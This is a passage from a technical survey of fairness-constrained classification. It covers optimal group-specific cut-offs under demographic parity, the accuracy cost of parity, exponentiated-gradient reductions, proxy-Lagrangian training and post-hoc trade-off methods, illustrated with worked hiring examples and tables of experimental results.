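### An example with two cut-offs

Suppose a company has equal numbers of male and female applicants. The men's probabilities of being suitable are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, and the women's between 0 and 0.8.

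| Cut-off for men | Cut-off for women | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 71.25% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 56.25% | 43.75% | 70.94% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 68.75% |

Even the best unconstrained rule is wrong about more than a quarter of the applicants, because the features leave most cases uncertain. Closing the entire 25-point gap in selection rates lowers accuracy by at least 1.25 points. The rule in the last row also equalizes selection rates, but it loses twice as much accuracy because it keeps the women's cut-off unchanged and rejects men who are far more likely than not to be suitable.

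Halving the gap lowers accuracy by only 0.31 points, a quarter of the loss from closing it. The first men to lose their offers have probabilities just above 0.5, so the original decisions about them were almost as likely to be wrong as right. Moving the cut-offs twice as far reverses twice as many decisions and doubles the average loss from each one.

This favourable trade-off depends on there being people near the cut-off. There are none in the earlier example with one feature, where 60% of men and 30% of women have an unbroken career, and 80% of the applicants with one are suitable, compared with 20% of the others. Each reversed decision therefore reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.6. If the groups are equally large, accuracy falls linearly from 80% to 71% as the gap shrinks from 30 points to zero, so halving the gap loses half as much accuracy as closing it. The most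 accurate rule also has to make some decisions at random. One version that closes the gap makes offers to all the women with unbroken careers and to a random half of the men with them.

Parity can reduce accuracy more when the classifier has better information. If the company in the table could tell exactly who was suitable, it would select 60% of the men and 40% of the women and be right every time. Equal selection rates would then require wrong decisions about 10% of applicants. Accuracy would fall by 10 points instead of 1.25, although the resulting 90% is still much better than 70%. The loss therefore depends on the features used as well as on the population.

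### Tolerating part of the gap

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, worked out the best cut-offs for any tolerated gap *δ*. If the unconstrained rule's gap is already *δ* or less, nothing changes. Otherwise, if group 1 has the higher selection rate, the cut-offs are

$$\text{group 1: }\ \tfrac12+\frac{t}{2\bar z}\qquad\qquad \text{group 0: }\ \tfrac12-\frac{t}{2(1-\bar z)}$$

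where $\bar z$ is again group 1's share of the population and *t* is just large enough to bring the gap down to *δ*. Raising *t* never widens group 1's advantage, so a program can find the right value by repeatedly halving a range, much as SearchFair does with its penalty.

The number *t* is also the rate at which accuracy falls as the limit on the gap tightens. In the example with equal groups, *t* is 0.1 at parity, so closing the last percentage point of the gap lowers accuracy by about 0.1 points, whereas closing the first point barely lowers it.

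Dividing by group size moves the smaller group's cut-off further. Suppose 80% of the applicants in the example are men. One more offer to a woman then changes the women's selection rate four times as much as rejecting one more man changes the men's. The best rule therefore moves the women's cut-off four times as far, to 0.34, and the men's only to 0.54. Both selection rates are then 57.5%, and accuracy falls by 0.8 points. Cut-offs of 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women would also equalise the rates, but would lower accuracy by 1.25 points.

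When many people share the same probability, as in the example with one feature, a cut-off can equal that probability. The 2022 theorem covers this case by allowing random decisions for people at the cut-off.

The last part of the gap is never cheaper to close than the first. Take any two classifiers and toss a coin for each applicant to decide which one to use. The mixture's error rate is the average of the two error rates, and its gap is the average of the two gaps. The lowest possible error, drawn against the tolerated gap, can therefore never rise above a straight line between two of its points, so the curve is convex. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove this for a broad family of disparity measures. (Their corollary for demographic parity drops the factor of 2 from the denominators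 of the cut-offs, but the theorem it follows from includes it.)

### Parity as a second prediction problem

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, express accuracy and parity in the same terms. They start from cost-sensitive classification, in which the two kinds of mistake carry different weights:

$$(1-c)\,P(\text{reject, suitable})+c\,P(\text{accept, unsuitable})$$

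At *c* = ½, this is half the ordinary error rate, so minimising it maximises accuracy.

For parity, they use the same formula with the sensitive feature in place of the label. Imagine someone who sees only the company's decisions and tries to guess each applicant's sex, guessing "man" for every offer and "woman" for every rejection. The guess is wrong for the women with offers and for the men without them. If $\text{FPR}_z$ is the share of women who get offers and $\text{FNR}_z$ the share of men who do not, then

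$$\text{selection-rate gap}=1-\text{FNR}_z-\text{FPR}_z$$

With a single cut-off of 0.5, guessing a person's sex from the classifier's decision gives the wrong answer for 37.5% of the men and 37.5% of the women, and the two groups' acceptance rates differ by 25 points. At parity, the two error rates add up to 100%, so the guess is no better than chance. Training with a parity limit therefore means searching for a rule that predicts suitability well but is a poor predictor of sex.

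The ratio in the p%-rule has a similar form. The women's selection rate is at least a fraction *τ* of the men's exactly when

$$\text{FPR}_z+\tau\,\text{FNR}_z\ \ge\ \tau$$

For the four-fifths rule, the women's selection rate plus 0.8 times the men's rejection rate must therefore be at least 80%. The cut-offs of 0.55 and 0.45 in the table give 78.75%, which narrowly fails. Multiplying both sides by a constant turns the left-hand side into a cost-sensitive error whose weights depend on *τ*. The ratio itself is not such an error, so the convexity result holds for the gap but not necessarily for the ratio.

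Menon and Williamson also prevent the opposite imbalance, in which women have the advantage, by applying the same limit to a classifier that reverses every decision. When the limit is on the ratio, this second condition compares rejection rates, so their two-sided limit is not quite the p%-rule, which compares selection rates in both directions.

Cost-sensitive training is an old technique with many existing algorithms, which later researchers adapted to enforce parity.

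### When the classifier cannot see the group

The same approach gives the best rule for a group-blind classifier. Let *q*(*x*) again be the probability that an applicant with features *x* belongs to group 1, here the men. An offer to this applicant adds to the men's selection rate in proportion to $q(x)/\bar z$ and to the women's in proportion to $(1-q(x))/(1-\bar z)$. Its effect on the gap is proportional to the difference:

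$$\frac{q(x)}{\bar z}-\frac{1-q(x)}{1-\bar z}=\frac{q(x)-\bar z}{\bar z(1-\bar z)}$$

An offer widens the men's advantage if the recipient is more likely than average to be a man, and narrows it if the recipient is less likely. Menon and Williamson weigh this effect against the gain in accuracy and find that the best rule has the form that Song and colleagues later derived for the covariance penalty. The rule makes an offer when *η*(*x*), which no longer takes sex into account, exceeds $\tfrac12+\lambda(q(x)-\bar z)$, where *λ* depends on the tolerated gap.

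If the features reveal an applicant's sex, *q*(*x*) is always 0 or 1, and the rule reduces to one cut-off for each group. If the features contain no information about sex, *q*(*x*) equals $\bar z$ for everyone, and the unconstrained rule already satisfies parity. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) also derives an optimum that depends on these membership probabilities.

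Parity can reduce accuracy much more when the classifier can't see sex. Suppose the company from the table no longer knows applicants' sex, and the features show only how likely each applicant is to be suitable. Men and women are equally common among applicants whose probability of being suitable is between 0.2 and 0.8, so decisions about these applicants don't affect the gap. Everyone above 0.8 is a man, everyone below 0.2 is a woman, and the whole gap comes from the offers to men above 0.8.

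The most accurate way to close the gap is to reject everyone between 0.8 and 0.9 and make offers to everyone between 0.1 and 0.2. Both selection rates become 50%, but accuracy falls to 62.5%, a loss of 8.75 points, compared with 1.25 when the company could see sex. An applicant with a 75% chance of being suitable gets an offer, while one with an 85% chance does not. Some objections to group-blind rules are based on results like this.

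Halving the gap now lowers accuracy by 4.1 points, nearly half the loss from closing it, up from a quarter before. The share is higher because even the first decisions to change involve people whose suitability is fairly clear.

The result is even worse in the example with a single feature. If the company doesn't use applicants' sex, it can equalise the selection rates only by giving applicants with and without unbroken careers the same chance of an offer. The most accurate way to do that is to reject everyone, which is right 53% of the time. If it used sex, it could reach parity with 71% accuracy.

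### How closely label and group align

What makes parity cheap in one dataset and ruinous in another? Menon and Williamson trace the cost to the alignment between *η*(*x*) and *q*(*x*), that is, to how closely the features that predict the label also predict the group. When accuracy is the aim and the best rule involves no random decisions, their result amounts to

$$\text{accuracy cost}=2\,\mathbb E\Big[\,\big|\eta(x)-\tfrac12\big|\cdot \mathbf 1\{\text{the limit reverses the decision about }x\}\Big]$$

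where the last factor is 1 for a reversed decision and 0 otherwise. The limit reverses a decision only if $\lambda(q(x)-\bar z)$ has the same sign as *η*(*x*) − ½ and is larger in size. For example, a likely suitable applicant loses an offer only if the features also point strongly enough towards the favoured group.

Parity therefore reduces accuracy more when the strongest candidates for an offer are also the people most easily identified as members of the favoured group. If the people most easily identified as men are spread among likely and unlikely candidates, the unconstrained rule may already have only a small gap in offer rates between men and women. Changing decisions for people whose probability of being suitable is near ½, and whose group is easy to predict, can often close the remaining gap with little loss of accuracy.

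Menon and Williamson illustrate this with a single feature that takes values between −1 and 1, all equally likely. The label is positive when the feature is above 0, and a person belongs to group 1 when it is above some number *m*. If *m* = 0, label and group are identical, and demographic parity lowers the best accuracy from 100% to 50%. If *m* = 0.5, the best accuracy under parity is 83%. Part of this improvement arises because group 1 is now only a quarter of the population, so equalising the rates requires reversing fewer decisions.

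Alignment also explains why, in the rotation experiment of Zafar and colleagues, making selection rates nearly equal reduced accuracy so much more at the stronger correlation. Even a better training algorithm could not have avoided a large loss at that correlation.

The measure is less useful for forecasting how much accuracy will be lost, because the formula for that loss contains *λ*, and finding the *λ* that matches a given limit means solving the original problem. An employer can look at the alignment of *η* and *q* to understand why parity reduces accuracy, but still has to compute the best rule to find out by how much.

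### Other kinds of parity and more groups

The 2024 work by Zeng and colleagues extends these results to what they call linear disparity measures. A measure is linear if it equals the average, over everyone, of the decision (1 for an offer, 0 for a rejection) times a fixed weight *w*. For the selection-rate gap, the weight is $1/\bar z$ for group 1 and $-1/(1-\bar z)$ for group 0. The best rule then makes an offer when

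$$2\eta-1>t\,w$$

The left side is the gain in accuracy from an offer, and the right side is the offer's effect on the disparity, multiplied by the weight *t*. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on choosing the most powerful statistical test for a given rate of false alarms. The same reasoning applies here because both problems maximise one total while keeping another within a limit.

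Some forms of error-rate parity fit the same pattern. Giving suitable men and suitable women the same chance of an offer requires a weight proportional to *η*. The cut-offs still differ by group when the classifier takes group as an input, but by different amounts. In the example with two equal groups, a single cut-off of 0.5 accepts 78% of the suitable men and 61% of the suitable women. Cut-offs of about 0.56 and 0.43 accept 71% of both and lower accuracy by 0.56 points, less than half the loss under demographic parity. The demographic-parity cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4 overcorrect by this standard, accepting 67% of the suitable men and 75% of the suitable women.

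With more than two groups and exact demographic parity, the most accurate classifier gives each group *a* the cut-off $\tfrac12+t_a/(2p_a)$, where $p_a$ is the group's share of the population. The numbers $t_a$ add up to zero, so if some groups' cut-offs are above $\tfrac12$, others must be below it.

Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, allow several sensitive features and a tolerated gap, measured as either a difference or a ratio. They compare each group with the whole population instead of with another group, so a 10-point gap between two groups of equal size counts as 5 points.

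They treat sex and race in two ways. The stricter version makes a group of every combination, and if the classifier takes both features as inputs, each combination gets its own cut-off. The weaker version limits disparities by sex and by race separately, so the fairness gerrymandering described earlier is still possible. A black woman's cut-off is then ½ plus one adjustment for women and another for black applicants. If the classifier doesn't take the features as inputs, the rule weights each adjustment by the probability that the applicant belongs to that group. With one binary sensitive feature, this is Menon and Williamson's rule.

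### What the optimum takes for granted

All these results describe the best possible rule, which may be any function of the features, but a real classifier usually has a restricted form. In the example with two equal groups, the best group-blind rule accepts applicants whose probability is between 0.5 and 0.8, rejects those between 0.8 and 0.9, and accepts those above 0.9. A classifier with a single cut-off on the same probability cannot do this. It can equalise the selection rates only by giving everyone the same decision, which yields an accuracy of 50%, compared with 62.5% for the best group-blind rule.

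The results also take the labels at face value, so any bias in past recruiters' judgements carries over into *η* and the accuracy cost.

No one knows the probabilities exactly, either. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, ask how much accuracy an employer must lose by working from limited records. Error comes from estimating each applicant's probability, as in any classification problem, and sometimes also from estimating the groups' cut-offs. Suppose the employer has 200 records from each group and sets the cut-offs so that exactly half of each sample passes. Even if the probabilities are correct, the groups' pass rates among new applicants will typically differ by around 5 percentage points in either direction.

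Zeng and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss that no method can beat on every data distribution of a given smoothness. The larger of the two errors determines the bound, so estimating the cut-offs sometimes adds no significant loss. A classifier that breaks the limit can be more accurate than the best one that respects it, so their measure of loss includes a penalty for exceeding the tolerated gap. Their method attains the bound. On the Adult data, it produced an average gap of 0.8 points when they asked for zero and 9.6 points when they asked for 10.

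That method meets the limit only approximately on a finite sample. In *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, Hou and Zhang (2024) adjust the output of any existing classifier to guarantee that the disparity stays within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, whatever the data distribution. The guarantee reduces accuracy more for group-blind classifiers, which rely on an estimate of each person's group. If the limit is very strict, Hou and Zhang find that the extra error may stop shrinking towards zero, leaving a classifier with little predictive value.

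Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the whole curve of the best accuracy possible at each tolerated gap. They need only each person's group and probability of a positive label. They use one part of the data to estimate the group sizes and the cut-offs for a given penalty on the gap, and the rest to estimate the error rate and gap that those cut-offs produce. They repeat this for different penalties to trace the curve. On artificial data, the curve had lower error than the trained classifiers they compared it with, as a true optimum should.

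Stricter limits and smaller groups both require more data. Under one of Sharma and colleagues' bounds, halving a group's share of the population can multiply the number of records needed to estimate its cut-off by sixteen. Their guarantees also hold for only one penalty at a time, and do not yet cover the whole curve when the program chooses each new penalty from the results of the last.

Menon and Williamson also turned the formula for the best rule into a simple method for building a classifier. They estimated *η*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) with two separate logistic regressions and inserted the estimates into the group-blind rule. Adjusting *λ* then changes the tolerated gap without retraining. On the German credit data, with age as the sensitive feature, this method was broadly competitive with the covariance constraint, and it had a lower error rate averaged over the two labels when the limit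 on the gap was strict.

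## Cost-sensitive reductions and learned constraints

The covariance constraint controls only a surrogate for the difference in selection rates, and Menon and Williamson's formula for the best rule needs good estimates of two probabilities. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed how to limit the difference directly with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted records. A separate program sets the weights, measures the resulting classifier's selection rates and changes the weights until the rates are close enough, so the learning algorithm needs no information about parity. Later methods kept this division but changed what each part learns.

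### Parity as linear limits

Write $s_a$ for the selection rate of group *a* and *s* for the rate among all applicants. Demographic parity means that $s_a=s$ for every group. Agarwal and colleagues turn each equation into two inequalities with a tolerance *c*:

$$s_a-s\le c,\qquad s-s_a\le c$$

Averaging the weights of two classifiers that meet these limits can produce one that breaks them, so the method averages their decisions instead. A randomised classifier *Q* is a list of ordinary classifiers with a probability for each. For each applicant, *Q* draws one classifier according to these probabilities and uses its decision.

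As with the coin-toss mixtures in the previous section, the error rate and selection rates of *Q* are averages over the list. Choosing the probabilities is therefore a convex problem even if the classifiers are decision trees or neural networks. In the earlier example with four applicants, an equal mixture of the two classifiers still selects 50% of the men and 50% of the women.

Other fairness criteria fit the same form if they compare averages over sets of people fixed in advance, such as all suitable men. Requiring offers to be correct equally often in each group doesn't fit, because the classifier determines who gets an offer.

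### A game between a classifier and prices

Let $v_k(Q)$ be the left-hand side of the *k*-th inequality, and give each inequality a price $\lambda_k\ge0$. The Lagrangian adds the priced violations to the error rate:

$$L(Q,\lambda)=\text{error}(Q)+\sum_k\lambda_k\,\big(v_k(Q)-c\big)$$

Agarwal and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms. One chooses *Q* to minimize *L*, and the other chooses the Lagrange multipliers, which can total at most *B*, to maximize it. If *Q* violates a constraint, raising that constraint's multiplier increases *L*, so *L* stays low only if *Q* satisfies the constraints. At equilibrium, neither algorithm can gain by changing its choice, and *Q* is about as accurate as the constraints allow.

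The program approaches the equilibrium in rounds. It keeps a running total $r_k$ for each inequality, starting at zero, and does the following:

1. Set the prices to $\lambda_k=B\,e^{r_k}/(1+\sum_j e^{r_j})$.
2. Turn the prices into weights and train a classifier on the weighted records.
3. Measure that classifier's selection rates and add $\eta(v_k-c)$ to each total, where *η* is the step size.
4. Repeat until neither side could improve on its average play by more than a small number *ν*, then return a mixture in which the classifier from each round is equally likely.

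The price rule is called exponentiated gradient, because a violation multiplies the price of the broken limit instead of adding to it.

For the second step, rejecting an applicant costs 1 if the applicant is suitable and 0 otherwise. An offer costs 1 if the applicant is unsuitable and 0 otherwise, plus a surcharge that depends on the group:

$$\delta_a=\frac{\lambda_a}{p_a}-\sum_b\lambda_b$$

Here $p_a$ is the group's share of the records, and $\lambda_a$ is the penalty for exceeding the overall rate minus the penalty for falling short of it. The record's new label is the decision with the lower cost, and its weight is the difference between the two costs.

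### One round with numbers

The earlier company has equal numbers of men and women. The men's probabilities of being suitable are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, and the women's between 0 and 0.8. Suppose the learner may use sex as an input and finds the best rule for any weights, with *c* = 0, *B* = 2 and *η* = 1.

In the first round, all the Lagrange multipliers are equal and cancel out, so every record has a weight of 1. The classifier selects 62.5% of the men and 37.5% of the women, which is 12.5 percentage points above and below the overall rate of 50%. The running totals become 0.125 for the two broken limits and −0.125 for the other two, which gives multipliers of 0.45 and 0.35. The difference between them is 0.1 for men and −0.1 for women. Dividing by each group's share of one half gives a penalty of 0.2 on offers to men and −0.2 on offers to women.

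| Record | Cost of rejecting | Cost of an offer | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable man | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Unsuitable man | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Suitable woman | 1 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Unsuitable woman | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With these weights, the best rule has a cut-off of 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. These are the theoretical cut-offs for exact parity, and both selection rates are now 50%.

The settings happen to suit this example. With a step size of 2, the surcharge would be 0.39, and the second classifier would select 38% of the men and 62% of the women. Using each of the first two classifiers half the time would make the selection rates almost equal, but accuracy would be 68.8%, compared with 70% for the best rule. Smaller steps and more rounds reduce this loss of accuracy.

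### What the guarantee covers

Agarwal and colleagues compare their mixture with the most accurate mixture of classifiers from the same family that meets the limits on the whole population. Their mixture's error rate is higher by at most 2*ν*, plus a statistical error that shrinks as the data grow. Its violation exceeds *c* by at most (1 + 2*ν*)/*B*, plus a statistical error that depends on the size of each group. For most families this second error halves when the group has four times as many records, so the guarantee is again weakest for small groups.

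The guarantee is loose at practical settings. With *B* = 20 and *ν* = 0.01, it allows 2 percentage points of extra error and 5 percentage points of extra deviation from the overall rate, not counting statistical error. The theorem's worst-case limit at these settings is about 100 million rounds, but the program checks its progress in every round and can stop much earlier.

A more serious condition is that the learner must find the classifier with the lowest weighted error in its family. For linear classifiers, minimising the error count is computationally hard, which is why surrogate losses were needed. In practice, logistic regression minimises a weighted logistic loss instead. This loss is a surrogate only for accuracy, and the program still sets its fairness penalties from actual selection rates.

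*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) proves a convergence result for learners that do not fully minimise the Lagrangian. If the learner comes within *τ* of the minimum in each round, the final distance from equilibrium grows by *τ*. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as *τ* increases, but an employer can rarely measure *τ*.

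### Random decisions

A mixture can treat two people with identical records differently. In the earlier example with one feature, the rule that closed the gap made offers to a random half of the men with unbroken careers. The company could give a rejected man in that group no reason except the coin toss. Tossing the coin once for all these men would leave a 30-point gap, whether the company accepted all of them or none.

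How many people this affects depends on the mixture. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, prove that the most accurate rule randomises only between decisions that tie for a person once the constraint penalties are included. If probabilities vary smoothly, almost nobody has such a tie. But a mixture from a few coarse rounds can randomise decisions for many more people. With the step size of 2, the two classifiers disagree on a quarter of all applicants.

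Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version without random decisions. With two groups, the surcharges satisfy $p_0\delta_0+p_1\delta_1=0$, so one number determines both. The employer can train a classifier for each value on a grid and pick the one whose balance of accuracy and parity it prefers. This resembles Lohaus and colleagues' search but uses weights instead of a penalty.

On test data, the grid search closely matched the mixture, although it sometimes missed the lowest disparities on training data. Grid search becomes impractical with more groups. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equal error rates. At 20 values per dimension, that means 8,000 classifiers for demographic parity and 64 million for equal error rates.

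### The experiments of 2018

Agarwal and colleagues tested the mixture with logistic regression and with boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. They used the Adult data, 7,918 COMPAS records, the Dutch census and a dataset of 20,649 American law students for predicting who would pass the bar exam. On Adult, they ran one experiment with sex as the sensitive feature and another with the four combinations of sex and a binary race feature. They trained on 75% of each dataset and tested on the rest.

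They compared the mixture with three older methods: Hardt and colleagues' adjustment of a trained classifier's decisions, and Kamiran and Calders' reweighting and relabelling. Reweighting changes the weights of records once, before training, so that label and group are no longer related. Relabelling changes the labels of people near the decision boundary.

The mixture matched or beat reweighting, relabelling and adjusting the decisions, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighting gave good accuracy for the parity it reached but often left a substantial disparity. Relabelling often produced classifiers that another method beat on both accuracy and parity. Adjusting the decisions removed the disparity almost completely, but sometimes with a higher error rate than the mixture had at the same disparity. Most methods reduced the disparity with little loss of accuracy, and the main exception was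 on the Dutch census data.

These results offer only limited support for the method because the experiments didn't compare it with the covariance constraint. All the classifiers also received the sensitive feature as an input, because Hardt and colleagues' method requires it at decision time, so the experiments don't show how the mixture performs when sex or race can't be used as an input.

### A surrogate for the model, real rates for the prices

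Training a complete classifier in every round takes a lot of computation for a large neural network. Alternating small updates to the model's weights and the Lagrange multipliers takes less. Selection rates don't provide a useful gradient for updating the weights, but a surrogate in the Lagrangian does. The multipliers then stop rising once the surrogate meets its limit, regardless of the actual selection rates.

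Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, noticed that only the model's step needs the surrogate. To update a price, the program needs the size of the violation and not its slope, so it can use the real rate. Their "proxy-Lagrangian" gives the two sides different objectives:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{model:}\quad&\text{minimise}\ \ \lambda_0\,L(\theta)+\sum_k\lambda_k\,\tilde g_k(\theta)\\ \text{prices:}\quad&\text{maximise}\ \ \sum_k\lambda_k\,g_k(\theta)\end{aligned}$$

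Here $g_k$ is the actual violation of the *k*-th constraint, $\tilde g_k$ is a smooth upper bound on it, and the weights, including $\lambda_0$ on the loss, sum to 1. The shape of each surrogate $\tilde g_k$ is fixed, and training adjusts its weight so that the actual rates meet the constraint.

Suppose the limit on the selection-rate gap is 5 points, the real gap is 3 and the surrogate estimate is 30. If the surrogate were used to update both the model and the constraint's multiplier, the multiplier would keep rising and training would sacrifice accuracy to close a gap that is already within the limit. The proxy-Lagrangian updates the multiplier with the real gap, so the multiplier falls.

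Because the two sides pursue different objectives, the usual equilibrium can be too hard to compute. Cotter and colleagues use a weaker equilibrium but choose the Lagrange multipliers under a stricter standard, low swap regret, which means that the program could not have done much better by replacing one multiplier value with another wherever it had used the first. The resulting mixture of models nearly meets the real limits. The accuracy guarantee is weaker because it compares the mixture only with models that satisfy the tighter surrogate limits.

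They also made the mixtures smaller. The program saves, say, 100 versions of the model during training, then solves a linear problem to find the probabilities of using each version that give the lowest error within the limits. With *m* limits, it needs at most *m* + 1 of the saved versions. An employer that can't accept random decisions can combine these few models by voting or averaging their scores, although nothing guarantees that the result still meets the limits.

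The test on the Adult data used linear models and an error-rate criterion instead of demographic parity. The model had to correctly identify high earners among women, men, Black people and white people at no less than 95% of the rate for all high earners. The table gives the results on test data for the two groups that the unconstrained model disadvantaged.

| Training | Error | Women's rate relative to all | Black people's rate relative to all |
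|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate for model and prices | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Surrogate for model, real rate for prices | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The surrogate alone overshot the target and raised the error rate by 1.3 points. The proxy-Lagrangian method had the same error rate as the unconstrained model, but it narrowly missed the 95% limit for both groups. It had met the limit exactly on the training data, so it had no margin when the data changed.

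### Parity on new people

A flexible model can overfit a parity constraint just as it can overfit labels. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) address this by splitting the records in two. Their algorithm fits the model on one part and sets the constraint penalties based on violations in the other, the validation data.

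The split helps because the validation data determine only one number per limit, the penalty for violating it, whereas a neural network may have thousands of weights with which to fit the quirks of its training records. In the versions of the algorithm that Cotter and colleagues analyse, the difference between the violation on validation data and the violation in the population depends on the number of limits and validation records, not on the model's complexity. The drawback is that the model learns from fewer records.

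They first tried a simpler version, which has no such guarantee, on artificial data designed to make models overfit. The limit required the model to find at least 97% of the positive cases. The competing method used both parts of the data for both purposes, so both methods had the same records. Splitting the data brought the models closer to the limit on test data and slightly lowered their accuracy. The split helped most with the largest neural network and least with a linear model, which is consistent with the theory.

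In a less encouraging outside test, *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) applied the two-part method to the Adult data with a limit on demographic parity. The method met the limit only marginally more often than ordinary constrained training did, and its error rate varied more. This may be partly because a model exactly at the limit on one sample will exceed it on about half of new samples, however the records are split. The paper's own methods let the user choose how often the limit should hold, such as 90% of the time, and achieved that frequency.

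### Learned example weights

The surcharges in the reductions approach are added to the cost of a decision, so a large one can reverse a label. If the surcharge on offers to men is 1.2, rejecting a suitable man becomes the cheaper decision, and the learner sees him as unsuitable. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019), Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum multiply instead of adding. They leave every label as it is and give a record with features *x* and label *y* the weight

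$$\tilde w(x,y)=\exp\Big(\sum_k\lambda_k\,c_k(x,y)\Big)$$

where $c_k(x,y)$ is what giving label *y* to this person contributes to the *k*-th fairness constraint. Training learns one multiplier $\lambda_k$ for each constraint, and the formula then fixes the weights of all records.

If the exponent is 0.5 for women with a positive label and zero for women with a negative label, the positive records weigh 1.65 times as much as the negative ones. If women with certain features have a 40% chance of a positive label in the data, a classifier trained on the weighted records will behave as if the chance were 52%, and will select them.

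Jiang and Nachum assume that the recorded labels are a distorted version of fair ones and that the distortion has this exponential form. Under that assumption, training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the fair labels, except that some kinds of applicant count for more than others. If the assumption is false, the weights can still equalise selection rates, but the labels they imply are not the true ones.

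In 2018, Emmanouil Krasanakis and colleagues proposed a different way to learn weights. Their method trains a classifier, recalculates each record's weight from the classifier's error on it, and repeats until the weights settle. A few parameters, which differ between the sensitive group and everyone else, control how an error translates into a weight. An outer search chooses these parameters to balance accuracy and fairness. Two people with the same label in the same group can therefore get different weights, whereas the surcharges for demographic parity are the same for both.

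### Many classes and several criteria

Boubekraoui and colleagues extended the exponentiated-gradient method to tasks with more than two classes, such as low, medium and high risk. They require every group to have the same chance of being assigned to each class, so nobody has to decide which class is the favourable one. Each record gets one weight per class, and the learner relabels the record with the highest-weighted class if that weight is positive.

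Their version can also limit gaps in both selection rates and error rates. The two criteria usually conflict, so the tolerance matters. In the earlier example, where half the men and 30% of the women are suitable, a classifier with equal error rates for both groups that accepts 80% of the suitable applicants must accept at least 55% of the unsuitable ones to keep the selection-rate gap within 5 percentage points.

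They tested three versions, for selection rates, error rates and both, on seven datasets with several classes. They compared the versions with ordinary logistic regression on three fairness measures and on the F1 score, which combines how often predictions of a class are right with how many of its members the model finds. In 90.5% of the comparisons, at least one version was no worse than logistic regression on either the fairness measure or the F1 score, and better on one of them. This figure is somewhat inflated because it compares the best of three versions with a single competitor. Predictions got worse on the dataset about crime in American communities and partly on one about obesity, the two with the most classes.

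The advantage was smaller over DEMV, a competing method that resamples the data before training an ordinary classifier. At least one of the three versions beat DEMV in two-thirds of the comparisons, but DEMV beat two of the three on a score that combines fairness and F1.

With two classes, the single-criterion versions are the same as the original 2018 method. On the Adult data, constraining only the selection rates produced larger differences in error rates than using no constraint. The combined version reduced every disparity that Boubekraoui and colleagues measured on Adult, COMPAS and the German credit data, though usually by less than a version that targeted only that disparity.

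### Setting the limit after training

All these training methods require retraining the model when the tolerated gap changes. Group-specific cut-offs avoid this because they can be recalculated from the same probabilities. But those probabilities come from a model trained without regard to parity, and in practice the trade-off between accuracy and parity can be worse than that of a model trained for the new limit.

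Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, train the model so that cut-offs applied later work better. They start from the strictest rule, which allows no gap, and consider how much accuracy each relaxation of the limit recovers. The gain comes from people whose probabilities lie between the strict and relaxed cut-offs. In the example above, relaxing the men's cut-off from 0.6 to 0.58 changes the decision only for men with probabilities between those values. If more of the men between 0.5 and 0.6 were close to 0.6, a small relaxation would recover more of the lost accuracy.

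Their method therefore learns a transformation of the features. An inner step fits the probabilities to the labels. An outer step adjusts the transformation to move people who fall between the unconstrained and strict cut-offs towards the strict one, while keeping predictions accurate. After training, a quick search finds the cut-offs for any limit. Group-specific cut-offs are already optimal when the true probabilities are known, so any gain must come from correcting the flaws of models trained on limited data.

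The experiments used Adult, COMPAS and two collections of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace. The table shows each method's hypervolume, averaged over five runs. Hypervolume is the area of combinations of accuracy and selection-rate gap that the method's classifiers match or beat, so higher is better.

| Method | New limit without retraining | CelebA | UTKFace | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
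| Sakata and Fukuchi | yes | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.801 | 0.816 |
| Group-specific cut-offs alone | yes | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.785 | 0.760 |
| YOTO, a network that takes the trade-off as an input | yes | 0.607 | 0.748 | 0.649 | 0.644 |
| EPO | no | 0.773 | 0.846 | 0.724 | 0.819 |
| FairBiNN | no | 0.692 | 0.888 | 0.755 | 0.841 |

On every dataset, the new method had the highest average among the methods that need no retraining. FairBiNN, which trains a separate model for each setting, did better on UTKFace and COMPAS. On Adult, the new method beat cut-offs alone by 0.016, which could be chance, because each method's results varied by about 0.04 between runs. On a second measure, which penalises bad settings, the new method was ahead on all four datasets, though again only barely on Adult.

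Sakata and Fukuchi's method handles only two groups and two labels, and it needs each person's group to apply the right cut-off. Chzhen and colleagues' method adjusts an already trained classifier without either restriction. It learns a weight for each limit and converts the weighted costs into a probability for every possible decision, so its decisions are random. If the sensitive feature is not available at decision time, the method uses an estimate of the probability that the person belongs to each group.

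## Classifiers that may not see group membership

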